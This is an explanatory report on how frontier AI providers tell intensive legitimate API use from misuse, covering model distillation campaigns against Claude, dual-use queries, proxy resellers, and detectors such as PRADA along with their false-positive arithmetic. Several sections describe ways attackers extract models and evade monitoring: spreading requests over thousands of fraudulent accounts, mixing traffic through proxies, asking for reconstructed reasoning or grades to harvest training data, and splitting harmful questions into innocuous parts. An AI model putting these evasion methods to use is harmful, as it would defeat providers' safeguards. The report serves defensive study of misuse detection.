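# Telling intensive legitimate use apart from misuse in frontier model access

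## Why heavy use and misuse can look the same

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to theirs through chat applications and through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. Some customers send thousands of requests a day, and the provider has to decide which of them are researchers, developers and businesses, and which are copying the model, seeking help with something dangerous or hiding who they are. It can err by leaving an abuser connected or by cutting off a customer who did nothing wrong.

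What separates the two groups is mostly their purpose, and purpose does not show up in traffic.

### What a provider can see

At signup, the provider collects a customer's name, email address and payment method. Each connection comes from a network address, which gives a rough location unless the customer connects through an intermediary. The provider also knows how many requests an account sends, when it sends them and their metadata. It can usually read the requests and answers later too, unless the customer has zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not store them.

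These records can be enough to identify somebody. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) identifies particular Chinese laboratories as the source of three campaigns to copy the company's Claude models. Anthropic traced them using network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, tips from industry partners. US agencies listed similar signs in a September 2026 advisory. WaterISAC, a security information service for water utilities, summarised these as fraudulent account creation, concealed origin and abnormal usage.

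A provider's records don't show why a customer wants an answer or what the customer does with it afterwards. An answer that someone reads once looks the same on the provider's servers as one that someone files in a training set. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion product. The studio defrauded users by telling them that the personas were human and charging them for messages, but Anthropic could see neither from inside an exchange.

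A provider may also not know how many people use an account. Proxy services resell model access and hide who the end users are. Anthropic found one account that looked by volume like a single very heavy user but was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Together, they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days.

An operator can also make heavy use look light by running an account network, a group of accounts that share the requests so that each account's use looks small. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, calculated that a relay of almost 300,000 requests, spread over 5,380 accounts and ten days, came to about six requests per account per day. Volume per account is therefore an unreliable way to tell misuse from legitimate use, whether that volume is high or low.

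### Three kinds of misuse and the people who resemble them

Providers use the word "misuse" for at least three things: copying the model, seeking help with weapons or cyberattacks, and getting around limits on who may have access. Each type requires different evidence to identify, and each resembles different kinds of legitimate use.

Models are copied by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The technique is ordinary. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, notes that developers distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, and that others may distil an open model if its licence permits. Distillation is unauthorised when the owner of the copied model has forbidden it.

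Definitions of forbidden distillation vary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* covers any systematic, unauthorised use of a model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another model. Anthropic reserves its term, "illicit distillation", for covert campaigns on an industrial scale. A start-up that quietly trains a small model on a few thousand forbidden answers could fall under OpenAI's definition but probably not under Anthropic's. IAPS's policy paper *AI Distillation Attacks* defines misuse by the intent to extract capabilities in violation of the provider's terms, and a provider cannot observe intent.

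Someone building a benchmark (a standard set of problems for comparing models) may send a model thousands of hard questions, ask for the working as well as the result, and store everything, just as a distiller does. The Frontier Model Forum lists the usual extraction methods (asking for step-by-step reasoning, asking the model to criticise someone else's reasoning, having it grade answers and explain the grade, and generating synthetic training data) and says that each also has benign uses. For example, a company may have permission to make training data this way, or may only want its customer-service bot graded.

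Anthropic's example of a prompt typical of the copying campaigns asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with complete and transparent reasoning. Any consultancy might write the same prompt. According to Anthropic, the misuse becomes clear when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow capability. This pattern is a much better signal than any single request, but a business that runs many AI agents from one template also produces volume, repetition and a narrow focus, as well as coordination if its departments hold separate accounts.

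Khilar measured this overlap using real chat logs and a monitor that looked for groups of accounts whose questions, taken together, were unusual for that week. Khilar then added groups of three or ten accounts that only worked through a public set of school maths problems, as a team evaluating a model might. The monitor raised an alarm in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as it did for distillation. Khilar's explanation is that ordinary users coordinate too. A homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company's scripts send near-identical prompts from several accounts. The logs came from consumer chat and used scrambled network addresses in place of accounts, so a provider that also holds payment and identity records has more information than this monitor had.

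With weapons and cyberattacks, even a single request can be hard to classify because it may be dual-use, meaning that the answer serves both protective and harmful purposes. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs to know this, and so does someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system. An attacker can also break an obviously harmful question into a series of innocuous ones. Refusing all such questions turns away legitimate virologists, but answering them all helps the attacker. The user's own explanation is weak evidence of intent because anyone can make one up.

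Several of Anthropic's cases remain ambiguous after an investigation. One researcher used Claude to compile an atlas of venom toxins and build a program for optimising them. The stated aim was to develop painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the atlas also contained starting points for paralytic agents. Anthropic let most of this work through by design, because its biological filter targets known weapons with catastrophic potential. The company concluded that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use fields.

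Security work has the same problem, because hired testers and intruders both scan for unpatched systems and write code to exploit them. One extortionist in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two firms they had broken into and extorted. Companies pay these bounties to outsiders who report security flaws, so if the claim is true, a record of the payments would have made the extortionist look like a legitimate researcher.

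Evading access limits is different, because the requests themselves may be harmless. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, and proxy services get around the restriction with false identities, stolen cards and stolen API keys. In 30 days of activity that it associated with institutions of adversarial states, Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Honest customers with unusual arrangements can look like evaders, such as a firm whose staff all connect through one foreign office, a software company that serves thousands of its own users through a single API account, or a person who prefers an anonymous email address.

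Evasion is also the easiest of the three to establish because it concerns facts about the account, not the user's intent. Anthropic banned the venom researcher for evading its regional restrictions, not for the toxin research. LawAI, a legal research institute, makes a similar distinction for distillation. It argues that the concept of theft would have no limit if it covered every breach of a provider's terms, and that the more serious legal question is whether the copier used false identities or otherwise got around access limits. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which suggests that the categories overlap in practice. A provider can therefore often close a false account without determining what its owner was doing, but such a ban applies equally to a civilian scientist in a blocked country and a distiller.

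### How much a flag is worth

Providers cannot read all their traffic, so they rely on classifiers, programs that sort requests, answers or accounts into permitted and suspect. A false positive is a legitimate request or user that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests, or of legitimate users, that it flags, and the choice between counting requests and counting users matters a great deal. Precision is the share of flagged requests or users that involve misuse.

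A classifier with a low false-positive rate can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, also depends on the base rate, the share of all requests or users that are misuse. Suppose 1,000 of a service's 1,000,000 accounts misuse it, and a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the legitimate accounts. It flags 900 misusers and 999 legitimate accounts (0.1% of 999,000), so its precision is 900 out of 1,899, or 47%.

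The same classifier gives very different results as misuse becomes more or less common:

| Misusers among 1,000,000 accounts | Misusers flagged | Legitimate accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 100 | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |

Writing $b$ for the base rate, $d$ for the share of misusers that the classifier catches and $f$ for the false-positive rate per account, the general formula is

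$$\text{precision} = \frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f}.$$

For rare misuse, precision exceeds one half roughly when $b$ exceeds $f/d$, which here is about 0.11% of accounts. A provider that does not know whether its base rate is above that point does not know whether most of its flags are right. It cannot look up the base rate because it can count only the misusers it has found.

The 0.1% rate in this example is not pessimistic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu and Guo, 2026) reports 0.3%, though for batches of traffic rather than accounts. If the same rate held for accounts, the precision in the middle row would drop from 47% to 23%.

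The calculation above assumes a 90% detection rate however few misusers there are, but a detector that looks for coordinated groups may miss a group that makes up a small share of accounts. In one of Khilar's tests, detection fell from 100% to zero as the colluding accounts shrank from 20% of the population to 0.5%. At shares of 2.5% or below, Khilar found no deployable detector that both kept its false alarms near the intended level and caught campaigns. Fifty colluding accounts on a service with 100,000 accounts would be a share of 0.05%.

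### Why heavy users bear more of the errors

Many classifiers judge requests one at a time, so the people who send the most requests get the most wrong flags. If a classifier wrongly flags a share $f$ of legitimate requests, the probability that a legitimate user who sends $n$ requests gets at least one wrong flag is $1-(1-f)^n$. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per request, that probability is 1% for ten requests, about 10% for a hundred, and 63% for a thousand. At ten thousand requests, a wrong flag is practically certain, and the user should expect about ten.

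So a rate that sounds negligible per request can be very high per customer, and an automatic ban after a single flag would remove most customers who send a thousand requests. The obvious remedy is to wait for several signs to build up. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) propose a defence against copying that triggers only when the length, wording and timing of the questions look suspicious together and persistently. They acknowledge that error rates per question may understate the risk to heavy users, so they also tested whole sessions and several profiles of demanding legitimate users. None of those profiles triggered the defence. The closest was a student asking rapid definition questions before an exam. For that profile, 95% of scores were at or below 0.57, against a trigger of 0.60, while the simulated attackers averaged 0.86. The gap to the attackers is encouraging, but each simulated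 session had only 50 questions, which a company's agents can get through in minutes.

The 63% figure also depends on errors being independent, meaning that one wrong flag doesn't make the next more likely. Real errors probably cluster, because a classifier that wrongly flags one question about viral proteins will tend to wrongly flag the next.

If 1,000 legitimate users send 1,000 requests each, and 1,000 of those million requests are wrongly flagged, the false-positive rate per request is 0.1%, however the flags are distributed. If the flags fall at random, about 630 users get at least one, and hardly anyone gets more than four or five. If they all fall evenly on ten virologists, each virologist loses 100 of their 1,000 requests, and the other 990 users notice nothing.

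Waiting for more flags before acting also fails when errors cluster. A provider that suspends an account after ten flags would suspend almost nobody if the errors were random, but all ten virologists if they were clustered. An average error rate across all customers hides this, so a provider has to measure errors separately for each kind of work to know whom they hurt.

Errors can cluster within one customer's traffic too. A company that sends one template a thousand times, with slightly different data, will get nearly the same verdict each time. Its chance of at least one wrong flag is well below 63%, but a wrong flag may stop the whole job.

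### Missed misuse against wrong flags

Most classifiers produce a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which it acts. Raising the threshold spares legitimate users but lets more misuse through. In the earlier example of a million accounts with 1,000 misusers, a stricter threshold might cut the false-positive rate per account from 0.1% to 0.01% and detection from 90% to 60%. Wrong flags would fall from 999 to about 100, and precision would rise from 47% to 86%, but missed misusers would rise from 100 to 400. Whether it is acceptable to miss 300 more misusers in order to wrongly flag about 900 fewer customers depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which these figures don't measure. The same threshold would hardly be justified for both sharing a forbidden login and working on a pathogen.

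The harm from a wrong flag depends largely on what the provider does next. In November 2026, a developer was trying to use Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, when he found his whole Google account suspended. Sharma (2026) reports in *A Google account ban just went viral* that Google called the suspension a mistake by its anti-hijacking systems and said it had nothing to do with AI use. By then, other developers had begun to ask whether it was safe to use Google's Gemini models from their main accounts, since one wrong flag could also cut off their email, photos and files. Google replied that misusing Gemini or Antigravity disables only that service, and only after a warning.

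Better tuning also has a limit, as a short proof by Khilar shows. Suppose that in one week out of five, some legitimate group sends questions with exactly the same statistical pattern as a copying campaign. A monitor that catches the campaign with probability $p$ will also flag that group with probability $p$, so this group alone causes false alarms in $p/5$ of all weeks. A provider that tolerates false alarms in at most 1% of weeks can catch the campaign at most 5% of the time. Cleverer analysis of the same questions can't raise this limit, so the provider needs another kind of evidence.

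One possible way to tell them apart is know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which verify who a customer is, and sometimes what the customer does, before or during service. Wybitul suggests ordinary identity checks, at under $2 per user, for access to moderately risky biological knowledge, and biosafety certificates for the riskiest. These are much harder to fake than a claim in a prompt, but they help less when the customer is genuine and the concern is the work itself. Anthropic describes a researcher who spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher hid behind a US server and an anonymous email address, but the institutional setting was credible. Valid papers would have confirmed the institution, but not whether the experiments were safe to assist.

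A provider can also check a flagged customer's identity before deciding whether to ban the account. Anthropic says it may require such a check when it detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and that it bans accounts that fail. Most legitimate customers who are flagged then lose a few minutes and some privacy, but those who have no acceptable document or will not hand one over still lose their accounts.

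## PRADA and the limits of judging by queries alone

Researchers began trying to detect model copying from users' queries several years before anyone distilled a chatbot. The models at risk then were mostly classifiers, which take an input such as an image and return a label such as "stop sign". In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that a customer of a prediction service could rebuild simple models from the service's answers, and Nicolas Papernot and colleagues soon copied neural networks in a similar way.

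The earliest monitors tracked either how much of the range of possible inputs a client had explored or how close its requests came to the border between two labels. Both methods suited only simple models such as decision trees, which reach a label through a chain of tests. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) objected that a legitimate client may also explore widely, and that nobody had measured how often the exploration monitor raised false alarms.

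PRADA introduces a detector of the same name, which works for neural networks and looks at the distances between the inputs a client submits. Copiers at the time usually had only a few real images and made more by altering these in steps of a fixed size, so certain distances recurred far more often than normal.

### How PRADA works

PRADA keeps a separate record for each client. When a client submits an image, the model labels it, and PRADA computes its distance from each of that client's stored images with the same label. This distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels. PRADA adds the shortest distance to the client's list. It stores the client's first image with a given label without recording a distance.

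To save memory, PRADA stores a later image only if its shortest distance exceeds a storage threshold. The threshold is the mean of the stored images' distances minus one standard deviation, and it never decreases.

In a simplified example, each image has two pixels and all images have the same label. A client sends (1, 1), then (4, 5), then (4, 1). The second image is 5 away from the first, and the third is 3 away from the first and 4 from the second. PRADA stores all three, with distances of 0, 5 and 3. Their mean is 2.667 and their standard deviation is 2.055, so the storage threshold is now 0.612. A fourth image, (4, 1.5), is only 0.5 away from the third, so PRADA adds 0.5 to the client's list of distances but doesn't store the image.

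Once the list holds more than 100 distances, PRADA tests after every request whether they follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. It drops any distance more than three standard deviations from the mean and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic for the rest:

$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i x_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest distance, $\bar{x}$ is the mean, and the $a_i$ are fixed weights from statistical tables. $W$ lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means the distances look normally distributed. PRADA raises an alarm when $W$ falls below a threshold $\delta$, which the provider chooses.

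This example uses ten distances to show the arithmetic, although PRADA would collect more before running its test. The numerator is the square of a weighted sum of five gaps. The gap between the largest and smallest distance has a weight of 0.5739, the gap between the second largest and second smallest has a weight of 0.3291, and the next three gaps inwards have weights of 0.2141, 0.1224 and 0.0399.

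| | Sorted distances | Weighted sum | Squared deviations from the mean | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary client | 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 | 5.43 | 30.0 | 0.98 |
| Copier | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 5, 6, 7 | 4.83 | 35.6 | 0.65 |

The copier here sent a few real images, then altered them in steps of size 2. With $\delta$ at 0.96, one of the settings Juuti and colleagues used for handwritten digits, only the copier sets off the alarm.

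In theory, honest clients should produce a bell curve because the distance between two random points in a box is nearly normal. But customers don't send random images, and PRADA records the smallest of several distances rather than a single distance, so the case for it rests on its experiments.

### What PRADA caught and whom it flagged

Juuti and colleagues protected two models, one that reads handwritten digits and one that recognises German road signs. They simulated 30 legitimate clients, who each sent 6,000 images from a public collection or of random noise. In another test, the client resembled a car that photographs the same sign 30 times as it approaches. The copiers used Tramèr's and Papernot's methods and two that the team had devised. The team tried one of its own methods only on the road-sign model.

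| Protected model | $\delta$ | Legitimate blocks of 50 requests wrongly flagged | Copying methods caught | Requests before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.96 | 0% | 3 of 3 | 120 to 5,560 |
| Road signs | 0.87 | 0% | 3 of 4 | 430 to 5,020 |
| Road signs | 0.90 | 0.6% | 3 of 4 | 430 to 5,020 |
| Road signs | 0.94 | 0.1%, leaving out the car | 4 of 4 | 430 to 5,020 |

PRADA detected every earlier copying method without a false alarm, as the team claimed. It missed one of the team's own methods, and detecting that one required a threshold at which the simulated car set off many false alarms. A car that sends many near-identical frames of one sign and then moves on to the next produces much the same list of distances as the copier in the example above. Juuti and colleagues concluded that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting.

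The error rates in the table are per block of 50 requests, not per client. A client who sends 6,000 requests fills 120 blocks, so if errors at the 0.6% rate fell at random, about half of such clients would get at least one wrong flag. But the errors weren't random, because most of the wrong flags at 0.90 must have fallen on the car. Without the car, the rate was only 0.1% even at the more sensitive threshold of 0.94.

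The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it looks. Khilar notes that a later detector raised no false alarms in 960 samples from 24 weeks of traffic, but that this only shows the true rate is below about 12%, because samples from the same week are not independent. PRADA's test on the digit model used only 15 simulated clients. Even if they had been a random selection of real customers, zero alarms would be compatible with wrongly flagging nearly one client in five.

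An early alarm may also come too late. PRADA detected the team's own method on the digit model after 130 requests, but by then the copy already scored about 83% on a measure of agreement with the original. On the road-sign model, the copy scored 32% at the point of detection.

Juuti and colleagues suggest either blocking clients that PRADA flags or returning wrong but plausible labels to spoil the copy. The second option could be worse for a legitimate client than a ban. A car company flagged by mistake, for example, would receive wrong labels for road signs and have no way of knowing. PRADA also has to store 1 to 30 megabytes of each client's past images, which a provider could not do for a customer with zero data retention.

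### When the copier's requests look ordinary

PRADA relied on copiers having to manufacture images. Knockoff Nets, a copying method PRADA was not designed for, sends ordinary photographs from public collections instead. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on a rival defence, compares the distances between queries in this kind of copying with those in legitimate use and judges PRADA unsuitable for detecting the copying.

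Several members of the PRADA team then helped build a detector for this kind of copying. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, used 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large general collection, to copy five image classifiers. The copies reached 75–97% of the originals' accuracy. The detector is a filter that judges each request separately. The team trained it to distinguish between the protected model's training images, used as stand-ins for legitimate requests, and 90,000 ImageNet photographs, used as stand-ins for the copier's requests.

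| What the protected model recognises | Copier's requests flagged | Legitimate requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Eye disease in retina scans | 99% | 1% |
| Road signs | 99% | 1% |
| Ten kinds of animals and vehicles | 96% | 4% |
| 200 bird species | 93% | 7% |
| 256 everyday categories | 63% | 44% |

The filter becomes less accurate as the copier's images overlap more with the legitimate ones. ImageNet has no retina scans, so the filter separates the two almost perfectly. But 42% of the everyday categories also appear in ImageNet, and there the filter is close to useless. Even at the 1% false-positive rate, a clinic that submits 1,000 scans should expect ten wrong flags.

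Atli and colleagues also considered a copier who knows what the model is for and collects suitable images. They expected the filter to do no better than chance against such a copier, and argued that the same holds for any detector that looks for off-topic requests. They thought that charging in advance for large numbers of requests, checking identities or limiting the rate of requests would slow copying but not prevent it, and would burden legitimate customers.

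They found that detection works better for models with a narrow task. But customers ask a frontier model about almost everything, so few questions are off-topic. Even so, *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) observes that most defences still assume copiers ask unusual questions.

### Karchmer's limit

In 2023 the theoretical computer scientist Ari Karchmer proved a limit on defences that only examine the pattern of a client's requests for signs of copying. He calls such a defence complete if benign clients can use the model freely, and sound if it stops adversarial clients before they can reconstruct the model. A defence with both properties would give provable security for some models, because a copier would have to behave like a benign client, and learning those models from benign requests alone is probably infeasible for any computer.

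Karchmer proved that no efficient defence of this kind can have both properties for every model that a decision tree of moderate size could compute. The proof assumes that learning parity with noise, a problem from cryptography, is very hard. The task is to recover a secret string of bits from clues about whether certain bits add up to an odd or even number, when some of the clues are wrong. If this is as hard as cryptographers believe, there are ways to learn such models through requests that no efficient program can tell from benign ones.

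Khilar's proof applies only when a legitimate group's questions match the copier's pattern exactly. Karchmer's also applies when the patterns differ, as long as finding the difference would take an infeasible amount of computation.

The theorem covers small decision trees, so it does not settle the matter for large language models. Its proof assumes that benign requests follow simple mathematical distributions, but nobody has such a description of what real customers ask. "Efficient" here means that running time grows moderately with the size of the problem, so the theorem gives no estimate of how many requests a copier would need or what they would cost. It also leaves out payment records, network addresses and identity checks. But these gaps are no evidence that language models are easier to protect, because someone distilling a language model needs only a useful set of answers, not a full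 reconstruction.

### Detectors for language models

No public study appears to have tested a detector on a frontier provider's real API customers. Providers run their own detectors but keep the methods secret, so the published error rates come from public datasets, consumer chat logs, simulations and one log from a smaller hosting service.

PRADA does badly on text. When Liu and Guo applied the original version, it flagged 51.6% of legitimate users' streams and 49.0% of copiers' streams. Their own detector examines 1,500 requests at a time. It turns each request into a point, so that requests with similar meanings lie close together, and compares the batch with batches of past legitimate requests. To score a pair of batches, it adds the average similarity within each batch and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. The score is near zero when both batches come from the same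 kind of traffic.

The detector caught every batch that came entirely from a copier, 93.7% of batches in which a tenth of the requests did, and 59.0% when the share was a twentieth. It needs a lot of traffic to work well, and with batches of 100 requests it caught only 4.8% of those with a tenth from a copier. The legitimate requests came mostly from academic datasets such as film reviews, news articles and quiz questions, though some tests also included medical questions from real chats. The false-positive rate of 0.3% per batch is therefore weak evidence of how often the detector would wrongly flag a business whose agents switch from one job to another overnight.

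That rate also depends on having records of past traffic that are free of copiers' requests. When Liu and Guo put such requests into 5% of the reference data, as could happen if earlier copying went unnoticed, the detector wrongly flagged 62.7% of legitimate batches.

Khilar's monitor for coordinated accounts had a more realistic test, using real conversations from the public WildChat collection. After fixing the design, Khilar ran the monitor on 17 later weeks of conversations that had not been used to develop it. Three versions caught campaigns based on a maths dataset in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks, but caught campaigns made up of real users' questions in at most 4% of weeks. Detection therefore depended on the requests being unusual, as Atli and colleagues had found with images.

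In the earlier weeks that Khilar used for development, 94–100% of the accounts in a flagged group belonged to the campaign, although the group contained only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts. However, Khilar had set the share of colluding accounts at 14–50% of each sample, and precision would be lower on a service where they are rare.

Khilar designed one version to pick up machine-generated questions, but it caught 94% of campaigns that used human-written maths questions and 79% of those that used machine-generated ones. It detects groups of accounts moving to an unusual topic together, whatever the reason. Ordinary use also changes over time, so thresholds that Khilar set once, on early weeks, later gave false alarms in 12% of weeks instead of the intended 1%.

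Simulated customers can make the problem look easier than it is. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) compares a simulated account in the middle of a distillation campaign with a simulated legitimate power user. The two overlap in requests per session (about 33 and 25) and in how harmless their requests look. They differ clearly in API use, with the distiller using the API 95% of the time and the power user 25%. But many businesses use only the API, so a detector that relied on this difference would flag them.

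The study closest to real customer traffic is *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026). Khilar added artificial campaigns to three hours of records from Chutes, a service that hosts AI models, with 2.2 million requests from real accounts. The study used only the times when each request arrived and when its answer finished, not the content of the requests.

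The method relies on accounts under one operator often taking turns. If eight programs share 40 accounts and each waits for an answer before sending its next request, no more than eight accounts are busy at once, and the number of busy accounts stays unusually steady. Khilar measures this steadiness by dividing the variance of the total number of active requests by the sum of the variances for the separate accounts. Unrelated accounts give a ratio of about 1. Eight programs that are each busy 80% of the time and pick among 40 accounts at random give about 0.2.

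Timing worked best for finding more of a campaign's accounts once some were known. When Khilar supplied a fifth of the accounts, the method ranked a random remaining campaign account above a random unrelated one 92–100% of the time within 20 minutes, for several common ways of sharing requests among accounts. When used to classify groups of accounts, it recognised 10 of 11 artificial campaigns on the Chutes records and wrongly flagged at most 4% of random groups.

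In a separate trial on Khilar's own servers, the method was most accurate at extending a group that simulated a legitimate company spreading one queue of jobs over ten accounts. The Chutes records also contained two real groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, and the accounts within each had sent almost identical numbers of requests. Khilar concluded that each group shared software that used its accounts in turn, but timing could not show what the operators used the answers for.

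## The campaigns to copy Claude and the signs that exposed them

Khilar's timing method could show that a group of accounts shared software, but not who ran them or why. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had established both for three campaigns against Claude. It accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and of using the results to improve their own models.

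A fourth accusation followed in June. In *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Freifeld (2026) reported on a letter from Anthropic to the two senior members of the US Senate's banking committee. Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with the Chinese technology group Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic called this the largest known attack of its kind on the company.

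| Accused company | Exchanges | Published link to the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure and a match with its product roadmap |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | None in Reuters' account of the letter |

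Even in the largest campaign, use per account looks modest. Alibaba's alleged total averages 640,000 exchanges a day, or more than seven a second, but only about 26 a day per account. A programmer's coding agent can make that many requests in a single task. Moonshot's campaign used only hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each over the whole campaign.

In September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI backed the accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named the same four companies and two more, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

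### What the requests and accounts gave away

Anthropic has five kinds of evidence: the content of the requests, their volume, coordination between accounts, the infrastructure behind them, and corroboration from outside its own records.

The content of a single request is almost no help in telling legitimate use from misuse. Anthropic's data-analyst prompt asks for complete reasoning, which a consultant would want for checking the results and someone building a model would want as training data. Every phrase in the prompt fits both purposes, so Anthropic relied on repetition across accounts instead.

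Some of DeepSeek's more revealing requests asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed and write it out step by step. This reconstruction is a poor guide to how Claude reached the answer, but it makes good training data. Other requests had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that its grades could serve as the reward signal for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. DeepSeek also asked for "censorship-safe" versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic believes this was probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to steer away from such topics. A scholar of censorship or a foreign company preparing a chatbot for the Chinese market might also ask for such versions, but neither would be likely to need the other two kinds of request as well.

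Volume was a less reliable sign than it appears from the headline figures. The smaller hosting service in Khilar's study handled as many requests in about 12 minutes as DeepSeek sent to Claude in its whole campaign. Anthropic put more weight on whether the volume was concentrated in a few valuable skills, and on how the traffic shifted. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. That is suspicious in a customer with a product to run, who would usually test a new model before switching. But a team that benchmarks models would do the same, because testing new releases is its job.

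The DeepSeek accounts were also coordinated. They shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and sent requests at synchronized times. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, or spreading work over several accounts, to improve speed and reliability and to avoid detection. Honest companies also balance loads for speed and reliability, but they have little reason to register accounts under false names. Moonshot made its coordination harder to see by mixing account types and ways of accessing Claude.

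The infrastructure and request metadata (the technical details that accompany a request) identified the companies, which changes how to interpret the content of their requests. Millions of coding requests that would look like ordinary work from a software company look like training data collection when they come from a rival model developer using false names.

Some of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges, however, may have been ordinary programming rather than distillation. Anthropic gave no breakdown. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to develop its own software, and Chinese AI companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams of developers. Using Claude for programming would still have broken Anthropic's regional restrictions.

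Outside corroboration was the best evidence because it depended least on how Anthropic interpreted its own logs. In some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors behave the same way on their platforms. Anthropic also caught the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. The timing matched the company's public roadmap, and the later release made Anthropic's inference about what MiniMax was building much more convincing.

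### How proxy services mix copying with ordinary use

The accused companies got around Anthropic's regional restrictions largely through proxy services. Anthropic calls the account networks behind these services "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one it bans. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

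*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article based on a report by the think tank ChinaTalk, describes account farms, suppliers of phone numbers for sign-up checks, brokers of fake identities and resellers of unused quotas. Developers in China can reportedly buy Claude tokens for as little as 10% of the usual price. The resellers keep prices low by collecting free credits, misusing educational and corporate discounts, splitting one subscription among several users or paying with stolen cards.

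Suppose a programmer, a translator and a distiller all use the same proxy. The proxy forwards each request through whichever account is free, so each account soon carries a mix of code, translation and distillation, at hours that don't match any one person's working day. A provider may still work out that the accounts belong together, but this doesn't identify the distiller, because only the proxy's operator can tell which customer sent each request.

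Mixing also weakens detectors that judge traffic in batches. Liu and Guo's detector missed more batches as the copier's share of the requests shrank, and a proxy with enough other traffic can make that share very small.

Proxies also log their customers' requests and sell the logs, according to the same article. The programmer's questions then become training data, even though the programmer only wanted working code. Examining the requests could not reveal this, because they were ordinary when the programmer sent them and the copying began only when the logs were sold. Khilar's monitor had a similar difficulty with campaigns made up of real users' questions.

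If the provider closes every account in the network, it also cuts off the programmer and the translator. If they are in China, they are breaking Anthropic's regional rules, but they are not copying anything, and the proxy may have cheated them. Researchers at the German security centre CISPA found that what one proxy sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a set of medical questions, compared with almost 84% for the model Google supplied. ChinaTalk's account of the market rests largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, so the prices and methods it reports are less certain than the existence of the trade.

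### The advisory's indicators and a university group

The three agencies advise providers to watch for heavy usage relative to the subscription price, new accounts that reach maximum use immediately, and enterprise-scale throughput. All three signs fit a proxy that resells cheap subscriptions, but they can also fit an honest customer.

A university group comparing AI models might open 40 new accounts and send Claude 200,000 benchmark requests in a week. Each account would average 714 requests a day, about 28 times the daily average for an account in the alleged Alibaba campaign. The group would also send more requests in that week than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in total.

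To test the first indicator, suppose the group buys 40 subscriptions at $100 a month each, and the same answers would cost five cents each through the API. The group pays $4,000 for the month and receives $10,000 worth of answers in the first week, so its usage looks abusive. At the same prices, an average account in the Alibaba campaign would use only about $38 worth of answers a month and attract no attention. Distillers may ask for longer answers, but the average account would use more than it paid for only if each answer cost more than 13 cents.

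If the group instead pays for each request through the API, its usage can't exceed what it pays for, so this indicator wouldn't flag it. It also wouldn't flag a distiller who paid the same way.

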